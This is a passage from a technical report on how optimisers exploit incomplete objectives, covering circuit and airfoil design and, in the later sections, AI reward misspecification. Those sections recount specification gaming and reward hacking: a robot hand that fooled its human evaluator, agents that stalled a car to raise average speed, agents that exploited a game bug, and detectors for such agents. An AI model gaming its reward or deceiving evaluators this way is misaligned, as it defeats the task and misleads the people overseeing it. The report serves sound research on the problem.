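so 100 copies without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 3%. On a production run of a million chips, that would be 30,000 faulty ones. A quick approximation is 3/n, which means that an engineer who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 copies without a failure.

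The calculation assumes that the engineer picked the design before drawing the samples. If she tests 100 candidate designs on 100 copies each and keeps one with no failures, the bound no longer applies. A design with a true failure rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If all 100 candidates had that rate, the chance that at least one passes would be over 99%. The bound applies again if she tests the chosen design on a new set of copies.

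Monte Carlo analysis can show how much a property varies, but only if the program computes that property and varies whatever causes the problem. In their 100 copies, Schwencker and colleagues saw the harm from breaking design rules because they chose to measure common-mode rejection, which was not one of the five targets.

### Measuring what earlier designs needed

The checks so far can be done using only the listed properties. To find an unlisted one, the engineer has to measure something new, and the best guide to what to measure is a list of properties that mattered in earlier designs. Data sheets for similar amplifiers give noise, offset, distortion and settling time. Records of past failures add properties that are not on any data sheet. In the amplifier example, simulating the response to one sudden change at the input would be enough to reveal the ringing.

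Some unmeasured flaws are obvious as soon as someone checks for them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that scored twice as well as two families of designs that another study had judged likely to be the best possible. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. A designer who checked its size, weight and cost would have rejected it immediately.

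A checklist works less well for unusual designs. It lists the properties that varied among designs people made, and a search can produce a design unlike any of them. An ordinary checklist for an oscillator would not have included checking whether Layzell's circuits generated their own signal.

### Parameters at their limits and rival designs

Two further checks can point to a missing requirement before anyone has named it. In the first, the engineer looks for parameters that the search left at the edge of their permitted range. If a transistor width has reached its minimum, a smaller width would probably have lowered the objective further. She should then ask what normally keeps designers from going that small. The answer might be mismatch or noise, both of which she can measure. The small number of cells in Cheney's robots was the same kind of clue.

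A parameter at its limit isn't proof of a fault. Designers often choose the minimum transistor length because short transistors are fast, and the limit may also be too tight. A search can also harm an unlisted property while every size stays well inside its range, and this check would miss that harm.

Listed values that only just pass also deserve attention, because Mukherjee and colleagues observe that synthesis tools often produce designs at the edge of acceptable performance. A small simulator error or temperature change could make such a design fail.

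Comparing designs from separate runs tests for indifference. The engineer repeats the search from different random starting points, keeps the designs with nearly equal scores, and compares their sizes, internal voltages and any properties that are cheap to compute. If the noise of ten such amplifiers varies by a factor of five, the objective does not control noise. If a share q of equally scored designs has a certain fault, then the chance that n independent runs produce both faulty and sound designs is

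1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

Let q be the chance that a run produces the first of two kinds of design. If q is 50%, two runs differ half the time, and ten runs almost always include both kinds. If q is 90%, ten runs include both only about 65% of the time.

Comparing designs from different runs can fail completely when optimisation pushes them all toward the same side effect. If lowering an amplifier's power always increases its noise, every run ends with a noisy amplifier, and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. Including an amplifier designed by hand helps, because a designer who was thinking about noise will have made a different choice.

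### Building a prototype

Testing a prototype avoids the simulator's errors because the measurements come from a real circuit. It can also reveal effects nobody thought to simulate, such as heat from a neighbouring component or interference through the supply wiring. Making a chip is slow and expensive, so engineers usually leave this check until last.

One working prototype is weak evidence about other copies and conditions. Thompson's tone detector ran on a real chip from the start, and it still failed at temperatures outside the range present during the search. If ten copies all worked, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for simulated copies. As in a simulator, a property of the prototype remains unknown until someone measures it or notices a symptom.

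### Telling the three faults apart

If a check turns up a problem, the engineer still has to find the cause. She can start with the values already listed in the output, which are the easiest to check. If those look good, she recomputes them under the same conditions with a better simulator or measures them on a prototype, and only then turns to unmeasured properties and operating conditions. She can identify the fault from the step at which the bad value appears.

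| Case | What exposes the fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier whose simulator reports 40 degrees of phase margin | The existing output | Wrong weight |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | The force, recomputed without the overflow | Simulator exploitation |
| Evolved lens system | The thickness of each lens | Unlisted specification |
| Automatically sized amplifier of Mukherjee and colleagues | The gain at a lower supply voltage | Unlisted specification |

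The last case is easy to misdiagnose, because gain was on the list, but only at 5.0 volts.

One design can have several faults, so finding one doesn't end the diagnosis. An amplifier might ring because phase margin had too little weight and also because the simulator left out some stray capacitance. Correcting only the weight would then improve the simulated phase margin and reduce the ringing in the real circuit, but not stop it.

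### What someone has to notice

All these checks depend on a person either thinking of the property in advance or recognising the fault on seeing it. Recognising a fault often takes experience. Marc Schoenauer's search for underground rock structures, another case from Lehman and colleagues, scored each proposed structure by a standard geological measure of how well it explained the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very highly and delighted the experimenters, but an expert dismissed them as absurd because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

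Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their simulated solutions regularly. Peter Krcah, for example, evolved creatures to jump and scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scored nearly ten times better than earlier ones. When he watched them, he saw that these creatures were tall poles with heavy blocks on top, and that they toppled and swung their feet into the air.

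An odd-looking result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's system found a solution to a logic problem that seemed to have too few rules. The experimenters expected a bug and tested every possible case, and the solution passed them all. It needed so few rules because it used the order in which the program evaluated them.

Visual inspection can also fail. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using a human evaluator's judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding the object.

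## Repairing the objective and limiting the search

Once a check reveals a missing property, the engineer can add it to the objective as a weighted term, make it a constraint, or require good performance over a range of conditions. These repairs work only for properties she can name. Other remedies limit the search, which gives it less opportunity to damage properties nobody has thought of.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
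|---|---|---|
| Add a weighted term | Another measurement for every candidate, and another weight to choose | Other unlisted properties, and conditions between the sampled ones |
| Add a constraint | Fewer acceptable designs, or none | Designs that meet the constraint but defeat its purpose |
| Optimise the worst case over a range | A simulation at every sampled condition, and some performance under ordinary ones | Unlisted properties at every condition |
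| Use only trusted building blocks | Any better design outside the library | Faults in how the blocks are sized and combined |
| Stay near a known design | Improvements that lie further away | Faults the known design already has |
| Stop early | Part of the possible gain | When to stop |
| Show a person several trade-offs | The person's time | Properties missing from the display |

### Adding terms to an airfoil's objective

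An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. A search can change its shape to reduce drag, but each simulator run gives the drag at only one flight condition. If the airfoil has to perform well at several speeds, the designer adds a weighted drag term for each speed. Airfoil design is therefore a clear example of what extra terms achieve.

Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, redesigned the RAE 2822 airfoil for flight at about three-quarters of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.74 (0.74 times the speed of sound), some of the air flowing over the top of this airfoil goes faster than sound and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. One search varied 40 shape variables to minimise drag at Mach 0.74 only. It eliminated the shock wave and cut the drag coefficient, a measure of drag that adjusts for speed and wing size, by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112.

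The search had formed a slight bump halfway along the upper surface, which slowed the air gradually at exactly that speed. At lower speeds, the flattened surface ahead of the bump caused a strong shock, and drag was considerably higher than on the original airfoil. Above Mach 0.74, drag rose rapidly. Drela then added more speeds to the objective.

| Sampled Mach numbers | Weights | Bumps | Drag over the whole range |
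|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 | one | 37% lower at Mach 0.74, considerably higher at lower speeds |
| 0.68, 0.74 | 1/3, 2/3 | two | lower mainly near the sampled speeds, with no improvement above Mach 0.74 |
| 0.68, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76 | 1/7, 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 | four | an attractive improvement, with the sharp rise in drag delayed to a higher speed |

Drela plots the drag of the two- and four-point airfoils as curves and doesn't give totals. Each bump sits where the shock wave forms at one of the sampled speeds. The four-point airfoil was the best of the three, but it also had a thin trailing edge, a hollow on its underside and a stronger tendency to pitch its nose down, none of which the objective measured.

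The effect was stronger on a slow airfoil that Drela had designed by hand in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. At low speed, the air separates from the surface and then reattaches, leaving a small bubble of stagnant air that adds drag. The bubble moves along the wing as the lift changes. When Drela optimised the airfoil for one value of lift, the search raised a bump that filled the bubble at that value. It made two bumps for two values and six for six. The airfoils optimised for one or two values were worse in practice than the original. Giving the one-value search more shape variables shrank the range of lift over which its airfoil reduced drag almost to nothing.

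The six-point airfoil also had small irregularities over most of its surface. Unlike the bumps, which arose because they reduced drag at the sampled conditions, the irregularities had almost no effect on drag, so minimising the objective did not remove them.

### How many conditions are enough

Drela concluded that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. Extra variables let the search shape finer details of the surface, so the designer has to space the sampled conditions more closely to stop the search from exploiting the gaps between them. With enough conditions, the bumps would merge into a smooth surface.

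Large problems therefore need a lot of computation. Drela's searches typically took several times as many steps as there were free variables. If a search takes three steps per variable and samples one more condition than it has variables, a 20-variable airfoil needs 60 × 21 = 1,260 flow simulations and a 40-variable one needs 120 × 41 = 4,920. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of simulations. Drela therefore advises designers to use as few variables as possible, though he warns that too few may rule out the best designs and that the right number is hard to know.

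Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned Drela's rule of thumb into a theorem. For a shape with m free variables, a weighted sum with fixed conditions and weights needs at least m + 1 conditions to avoid favouring the sampled ones. The proof has three steps:

1. At the best design, the weighted slopes of drag at the r sampled speeds cancel out. Each slope is therefore a combination of the others, and together they span at most r − 1 directions.
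2. If r is no larger than m, the design space has at least one direction left over. A small move in that direction leaves drag at every sampled speed unchanged, apart from effects that shrink with the square of the move.
3. At an unsampled speed where drag does slope in that direction, a small move one way or the other reduces drag in proportion to the move. The old design therefore stops being the best as soon as the designer adds that speed to the sum, whatever the weights.

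A made-up airfoil with two shape variables, x and y, shows the size of the effect. Let its drag at three speeds be

D₁ = 1 + (x − 1)² + y²

D₂ = 1 + (x + 1)² + y²

D₃ = 1 + x² + (y − 1)²

If the objective adds D₁ and D₂ with equal weights, the best design is x = 0, y = 0, where all three drags are 2. Raising y to 0.1 increases the two sampled drags to 2.01 and lowers the third to 1.81. The search rejects this change, although nearly any designer who cared about the third speed would accept it.

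The theorem does not quantify how much a designer loses by sampling too few speeds. Li and colleagues tested this on an airfoil with 20 free variables, for which the theorem requires 21 speeds. They sampled only four, between Mach 0.7 and 0.8, and measured the drag at 24 speeds across that range. They compared a fixed weighted sum with two alternatives. One shifts the four sampled speeds at random after every step. The other, their own "profile" method, searches at each step for a change that reduces drag by about the same percentage at all four speeds.

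| Method | Smallest reduction in drag | Largest reduction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Weighted sum with shifting speeds | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| Profile method | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |

The fixed weighted sum produced dips in drag at its four speeds, as the theory predicts, but it still gave lower drag across the range than the profile method. Li and colleagues explain that their method uses only local slopes, so it can fail to reach a better airfoil if every small step would increase drag at one of the sampled speeds.

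The result is less surprising given the starting point, a simple symmetrical airfoil called the NACA 0012. Padula and Li, in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, call it a poor choice for these speeds, so large improvements were easy to find. Drela's airfoil for Daedalus was already good, and the damage between sampled conditions outweighed the gains. A few extra terms may therefore be enough for a rough first design but not for refining a good one. Both NASA studies used a simulator that ignores air friction, which limits how far their drag figures apply to real wings.

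### The worst case and moving test conditions

Instead of minimising average drag, an engineer can minimise the worst drag over the range. In practice she can compute drag at only a finite number of operating conditions, so the drag between them remains unmeasured. Li and colleagues prove that a solution to the weighted sum also satisfies the optimality conditions of a worst-case problem with suitable weights. Minimising the worst case therefore still requires m + 1 operating conditions.

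Shifting the sampled conditions during the search takes much less computation. The search can't settle on a shape that suits four particular speeds if those speeds keep changing. In the NASA test, this removed the dips without requiring more sampled speeds at each step. The benefit isn't guaranteed, though, as Padula and Li found very little difference between fixed and random speeds when their search also took small, controlled steps. With a particle swarm, the program also has to recompute the stored best scores whenever the conditions change, because scores from easier and harder conditions aren't comparable.

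For a circuit, the range might cover temperature and supply voltage. Optimising an amplifier's worst-case gain over that range protects the gain but not any unlisted property. The amplifier could, for example, meet its gain limit and still ring at every temperature. The search also gives up some performance under ordinary conditions to improve the worst case.

### Measuring something closer to the goal

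The designer can replace the quantity she optimises instead of adding terms to it. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, tried this with a hybrid of particle swarm optimisation and a related method. They first minimised drag in the usual way at Mach 0.75, which cut the drag coefficient by 95%, from 0.0234 to 0.0011. Optimising for both Mach 0.73 and 0.75 gave a coefficient of 0.0012 at each speed. Both airfoils performed poorly away from their design speeds, because a shape that avoids a shock wave at one speed develops one when the speed changes slightly.

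Airlines care about low drag partly because it lets an aircraft fly further. Poole and colleagues therefore used the swarm to maximise a standard measure of range, the Mach number times lift divided by drag. They allowed the speed to vary as well as the shape, but kept the total lift fixed. The search settled on a lower speed, about Mach 0.69, and again produced airfoils without a shock wave.

The range measure had left out induced drag, the drag that a wing of finite length produces as it generates lift. Induced drag increases at lower speeds, where a wing needs a higher lift coefficient to hold the aircraft up, but a simulation of a cross-section doesn't include it. Poole and colleagues added a term for it. When the term's coefficient was large enough, the best speed rose to between Mach 0.78 and 0.79 and the best airfoil had a weak shock wave. This airfoil had less drag than the original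 at every speed they tested. With a smaller coefficient, which represents a long, narrow wing, most of the optimised airfoils still had no shock.

A search for range needs one simulation per candidate, the same as a one-point search for drag and half as many as a two-point search. But the new objective also left something out, and the designers needed to understand aircraft well enough to find it. The test somewhat favoured their method, because they compared the airfoils using the same induced-drag coefficient that the swarm had optimised for.

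### Adding constraints

A constraint prevents the search from trading a property away, but a design can satisfy it in ways the designer did not intend. When Drela ran the Daedalus search with only the lift fixed, the airfoil became too thin to build, so he specified its thickness at two points. He also had to fix the trailing-edge angle and prevent a sharp, chisel-like leading edge. The search kept increasing the wing's tendency to twist, which would have required a heavier structure, so he had to hold the pitching moment constant as well. He needed several attempts to arrive at these constraints.

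On the RAE 2822 airfoil, Drela first fixed the thickness at one point, 35% of the way back from the leading edge. The search reduced drag by 40%, but it thinned the rest of the region that holds the wing's main structural box. Drela then replaced the constraint with a limit on the average strain in that box. The thickness became reasonable, but the underside developed a deep hollow in front of the box that might be impractical to build. In each case he recognised the missing requirement only after seeing the result.

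Drela concluded that designing an airfoil by optimisation still takes trial and error, but the designer now adjusts the problem statement instead of the shape. He thinks nobody can write a complete set of constraints at the start without extensive experience of closely related designs.

Constraints also make the search harder. A swarm may start with no acceptable designs, and adding penalties for violations means choosing weights again. Poole and colleagues avoid this by dividing the particles into two groups at every step. Particles that satisfy all the constraints minimise the objective, and the others minimise only their total violation until they become acceptable. A low objective value cannot compensate for a broken constraint. The total violation still combines different quantities on a common scale, but that scale affects how particles reach the acceptable region, not how acceptable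 designs rank.

### Generic rules and trusted blocks

Writing constraints separately for every design takes a lot of work. The work is easier for analog circuits, because most of them consist of a few standard parts. A current mirror, for example, has to obey the same rules whichever amplifier it belongs to. An engineer can write the rules once for each kind of transistor pair, and a program can then find every pair of that kind in a new circuit and apply the rules to it. In this way, about 30 generic rules expand to between 185 and 331 rules per circuit.

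Schwencker and colleagues showed the effect of omitting such rules in their amplifier experiment, and they derive the rules for current mirrors, differential pairs, level shifters and complementary pairs. Checking the rules needs no extra simulations, because the program can take the necessary voltages and currents from a calculation it has to perform anyway. The rules also cover what experienced designers look for, so they protect against mistakes that an engineer new to the circuit might not think of.

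The rules cover whether a circuit's parts work properly, but not whether the circuit as a whole is useful. In *LOADBench*, for example, Leibl, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset of more than 100 operational amplifiers and sized each with a genetic algorithm that looks for many trade-offs at once. The search enforced symmetry and the sizing rules, but the limits on performance were deliberately loose so that they would not hinder exploration. An amplifier could have a gain of 0 decibels, which means it doesn't amplify, and could draw up to one watt, 10,000 times the 100-microwatt limit in the opening example of the ringing amplifier.

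Leibl and colleagues used a full set of design rules and measured 14 properties, optimising 12 of them, including phase margin, area, offset and slew rate. They still report that some of the resulting designs are irrelevant for practical use. They also warn that designs may show unwanted behaviour over time that their short simulation of changing signals did not catch; ringing is an example of such behaviour.

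A stricter approach limits which circuits the search can build. MOJITO, a program by Trent McConaghy and colleagues, chooses the arrangement and sizes of an amplifier's parts, but builds every candidate from a library of blocks that designers already trust. Layzell's accidental radio receiver came from random networks of transistors, and a library of standard amplifier stages would exclude nearly all such networks. It would also exclude useful circuits that nobody has thought of. The search can still size the blocks badly, so this approach also needs the sizing rules.

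John Koza's group gave its search more freedom by designing amplifiers with genetic programming, which evolves structures as well as numbers. They scored the designs with a 16-part fitness measure. The more freely a search can arrange components, the more the objective has to specify, because fewer properties are fixed in advance. A weighted sum of 16 quantities also requires 15 exchange rates, compared with three for a sum of four.

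Airfoil designers can also build from trusted blocks. Poole and colleagues built every shape from 12 patterns of variation extracted from a library of existing airfoils, which reduces the number of variables and tends to keep new shapes similar to existing ones. Even so, their one- and two-point searches produced airfoils that performed badly away from the sampled speeds. Restricting the shapes rules out some faults, but designers still need to check operating conditions separately.

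### Staying near a known design

A good existing design has many properties that nobody listed, because the people who developed it noticed and corrected its faults. A search that stays close to that design is likely to keep most of these properties, even if the designer doesn't know what they are.

In the current-sharing example, the objective leaves out the third part. Suppose the engineer starts from the design (3, 3, 6), whose true value is 5.91, and limits how far the search may change each part.

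| Largest change allowed in any part | Final design | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.5, 3.5, 5 | 5.98 |
| 2 units | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
| 3 units | 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 5.97 |
| 6 units | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |

Any limit from one to three units gives a better design than the starting design, so the engineer doesn't have to choose the limit precisely. But she can't use the objective to find the best limit, because its value keeps improving as the limit grows.

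Li and colleagues use a milder version in their profile method. Each step makes the smallest change that gives the required reduction in drag. They reason that designers have less confidence in an airfoil that differs greatly from the original. The final airfoils still differed from the starting shape by about a quarter, on a measure that compares all the design variables, but searches with three, four and eight sampled speeds ended within 3% of each other. Choosing the smallest change gives the program a rule for selecting among designs with equal scores, which makes the result less arbitrary.

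The size of the steps may matter more than the number of terms. One of Padula and Li's runs used four fixed speeds and in practice allowed drag to increase at any of them, as an ordinary weighted sum does. Unlike a typical search, it took small, controlled steps that changed the airfoil as little as possible. After 50 steps, its drag across the range was very close to that of a run with 21 speeds, which satisfied the theorem and did about five times as much work per step. This suggests that limiting the search can sometimes replace many extra terms, though the evidence is only two runs on one airfoil.

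AI researchers have tried a related remedy that penalises an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.

### Stopping early

Of the ways to limit a search, stopping early takes the least computation because it runs fewer simulations. In the fixed weighted-sum run by Li and colleagues, the airfoil at step 25 had no dips at the four sampled speeds, but it clearly had them when the run finished seven or eight steps later. Most of the general improvement came before the search adapted the shape to the particular speeds in the objective.

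Li and colleagues could see this because they plotted drag at 24 speeds, at least 20 of which the search did not use. The objective alone did not reveal the problem. Early stopping therefore works best when the engineer keeps a test out of the search, repeats it from time to time, and stops when its results begin to get worse. If she has no such test for the property that is deteriorating, she has to guess when to stop.

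### Sampling from ordinary designs

Quantilisation gives a numerical guarantee against harms that nobody has listed. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) to limit how hard an AI system optimises an imperfect objective, and it applies equally to circuit design. The method starts with a source of ordinary designs, such as the amplifiers that experienced engineers would produce for a given job. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

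Let p(x) be the probability that the ordinary source produces design x. Picking from the best fraction q produces any given design with a probability of at most p(x)/q. For any harm c(x) that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

Σ c(x) × (new probability of x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ c(x) p(x)

With q at 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary design. The proof does not depend on what c measures, so the bound covers noise, ringing and faults that nobody has identified.

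The table shows the trade-off if scores follow a normal distribution and one ordinary design in 10,000 has a serious hidden fault.

| Designs sampled from | Average score, in standard deviations above the ordinary mean | Highest possible fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary designs | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |

Each tenfold tightening of the selection improves the score by less than the previous one but multiplies the maximum possible fault rate by ten. The fault rate reaches that maximum when all the faulty designs are among the top scorers, which can happen if the fault itself improves the score, as when a circuit saves power by allowing more noise. If the fault is unrelated to the score, selecting high scorers doesn't change its rate, and the engineer is no worse off than with an ordinary design. Quantilisation thus limits the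 damage that selecting for high scores can do.

An engineer can get a similar guarantee by drawing 100 ordinary designs, simulating them and keeping the best. A design x can only be chosen if it appears among the 100, so its chance of being chosen is at most 100 times p(x). A swarm that simulates 100 candidates has no such bound, because it moves away from the starting designs and can reach ones the ordinary source would almost never produce.

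The guarantee depends on that source being safe. If 1% of ordinary amplifiers have the fault, sampling from the top 1% gives a bound of 100%, which is useless. A program must also be able to sample from the source, and a new type of circuit may have no ordinary designs to draw on. Finally, quantilisation gives up the exceptional designs that make automatic search attractive.

### Showing a person the trade-offs

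The remaining remedy is to have the program return a set of Pareto-optimal designs and let an engineer choose between them. She doesn't need to fix the weights in advance, and she may notice that a small sacrifice in one property brings a large gain in another. Padula and Li similarly found that cautious and more adventurous settings led to different airfoils that all reduced drag, and they conclude that such a problem has many good candidates and no single right answer.

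The set becomes too large for an engineer to compare properly as the list of properties grows. Suppose a program generates 1,000 random designs whose costs are independent of each other. With two costs, only seven or eight designs are Pareto-optimal on average. With 12 costs, the probability that one design beats another on all of them is only 1 in 4,096 (2¹²), so on average more than three-quarters of the 1,000 remain. The costs of a real circuit are not independent, but the same problem appears in the dataset of Leibl and colleagues. Their searches optimised 12 quantities and returned about 1,000 Pareto-optimal designs for each amplifier, close to the search's full population of 1,024.

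Strict limits on most of the properties remove designs that nobody would use and leave two or three quantities to compare. The engineer can then pick perhaps ten clearly different designs and simulate properties that the search did not measure, such as noise, distortion and the response to a sudden change at the input. If all ten ring, she needs to change the objective and run the search again.

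## Reward functions for game, driving and recommendation systems

When an optimised amplifier rings in simulation, the engineer loses only computing time. But an AI system may act in the world before anyone notices a fault in its reward function, and correcting the function afterwards doesn't undo any damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward.

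### A box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. Suppose it earns 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.01 for each step, and that going around the vase takes two extra steps. The direct route then scores 0.02 more, however much the vase is worth.

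Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly indifferent to the vase. In the terms this report uses for circuits, the objective also creates pressure, because the robot can raise its score by using the floor the vase occupies. If the vase were in a far corner, the objective would still be indifferent to it but would create no pressure.

A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The same reasoning supports keeping an optimised circuit close to a proven design.

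"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats side effects separately from reward hacking. A robot that breaks a vase while moving a box causes a side effect, but it still completes its task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could hack its reward by disabling its camera, which defeats the task. Later researchers often use "reward hacking" for both.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a small test of this problem. A simulated agent on a grid earns reward only for reaching a goal, but a crate blocks its way. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the crate down into a corner and can't get it out again. The agent can also take a longer route and push the crate sideways, which leaves it able to move the crate back.

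### Nine faulty rewards

Grid tests are tiny, and their designers know in advance what will go wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used larger simulations to study how the effects of faulty rewards change as agents become more capable. For each simulation, they wrote a "true" reward for what the designer wants, trained agents on a faulty version of it, and scored the agents on both.

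The agents worked in four environments:

- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that imitate human drivers.
- In the epidemic simulation, it raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of social distancing each day, for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- In the Atari game *Riverraid*, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.
- In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

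Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt sort the faults into three kinds. A reward with the wrong weight measures the right quantities but gets their relative importance wrong. One with the wrong concept substitutes another quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time. One with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over only part of the relevant area or time.

| Environment | Faulty reward | Kind of fault | True reward as networks grew |
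|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weight | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weight | No fall |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Sudden fall |
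| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No fall |
| *Riverraid* | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of total cost | Concept | Gradual fall |

One of these rewards leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause, and another leaves out the cost of insulin. A third measures speed only near the merge and leaves out the rest of the road, much as a circuit designer might check gain at only one supply voltage. The true reward fell in all three cases, compared with two of the other six. These nine cases can't show how often omissions cause harm, because the experimenters constructed them to be faulty, but the pattern fits the theorem on omitted attributes.

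The average-speed reward produced the clearest failure, in a task where the agent's car had to join a motorway from a slip road. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

When the reward is average speed, the score can be higher if a waiting car never merges. In a made-up example, ten cars travel at 30 metres per second and an eleventh waits to join. If merging slows the ten to 27 and the new car reaches 25, the average speed is 295/11 = 26.8. If the eleventh car never moves, the average is higher, at 300/11 = 27.3, even though its passengers never arrive.

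In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored well on everything the reward measured. The true reward also counted the political damage from imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

This counts as a failure only if one accepts the experimenters' true reward. A health official might prefer the earlier restrictions. The glucose result is even more debatable, because the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They also used more insulin, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt judged them from the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin covers its cost only if it prevents at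 least one visit per 4,200 units or so. It prevented fewer, but a patient with good insurance might still choose the safer treatment.

One of the *Riverraid* reward functions favoured staying alive and shooting little, while the true reward was the game's score. The first did no harm because the two objectives were compatible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. A few agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock continued.

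Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also varied capability through the precision of an agent's actions, the quality of its information and the length of its training. When the traffic agent could set its acceleration more precisely, the faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the epidemic agent better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect. In *Riverraid*, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the current-sharing example. Larger networks had not lowered it.

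In most cases the faulty reward and the true one were positively correlated before training, but the true reward still fell, so checking for this correlation beforehand would not have been a reliable safeguard. The correlation stayed positive even in fully trained agents, except for the average-speed reward on the merging road.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested whether a program could detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another reached 88.1% on the epidemic task and 57.1% on the reward with the wrong scope. Every detector they report did poorly on at least one task, so a designer who doesn't know the fault can't tell which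 detector to use.

These results date from 2022, and some of the networks were very small. The trusted agent in one traffic task had a single hidden layer of four units. The thresholds at which behaviour changed apply to those agents and simulators and do not predict when a current system would fail. But good behaviour in a weaker agent may still give little warning of what a stronger one will do with the same reward.

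### Crash rates implied by a driving reward

People can judge a weight more easily when it is expressed as something they already have views about. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) converts the weights in a driving reward into the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected score. Below that rate, the reward favours driving.

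They apply the method to a published reward for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which stays parked waits until the 20-second limit. The three possible outcomes score:

- successful crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
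- staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

If p is the chance of a successful crossing, driving and parking score the same when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one attempt out of six. At that rate there are 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through another. With a crossing of about 20 metres, the car travels

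(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 kilometres per collision

The conversion shows that a penalty of 10 is small, even though it is 1,000 times the step cost of 0.01. By the same equation, a crash penalty of C puts the balance point at (C − 0.9)/1.8 successful crossings per crash. A stricter designer who wanted the balance point at one crash per 100,000 kilometres, or about five million crossings, would need a C of about nine million.

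The crash rate also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. One version of the same intersection task has an obstructed view and a 60-second limit. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, staying parked scores −3, and the balance point falls to p = 7.1/10.9 = 0.65. The longer limit makes the reward favour driving even when more than a third of attempts end in a crash.

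Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the reward for crashing halfway through a drive with the reward for staying parked, and crashing scored higher in seven. Under one of these seven reward functions, the car earned 1 for each metre of progress and lost 0.00002 for a total collision. After small adjustments for speed and leaving the lane, crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501, while staying parked scored 0.

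None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The estimates depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same overall conclusion.

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose, because an untrained agent crashes often and a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

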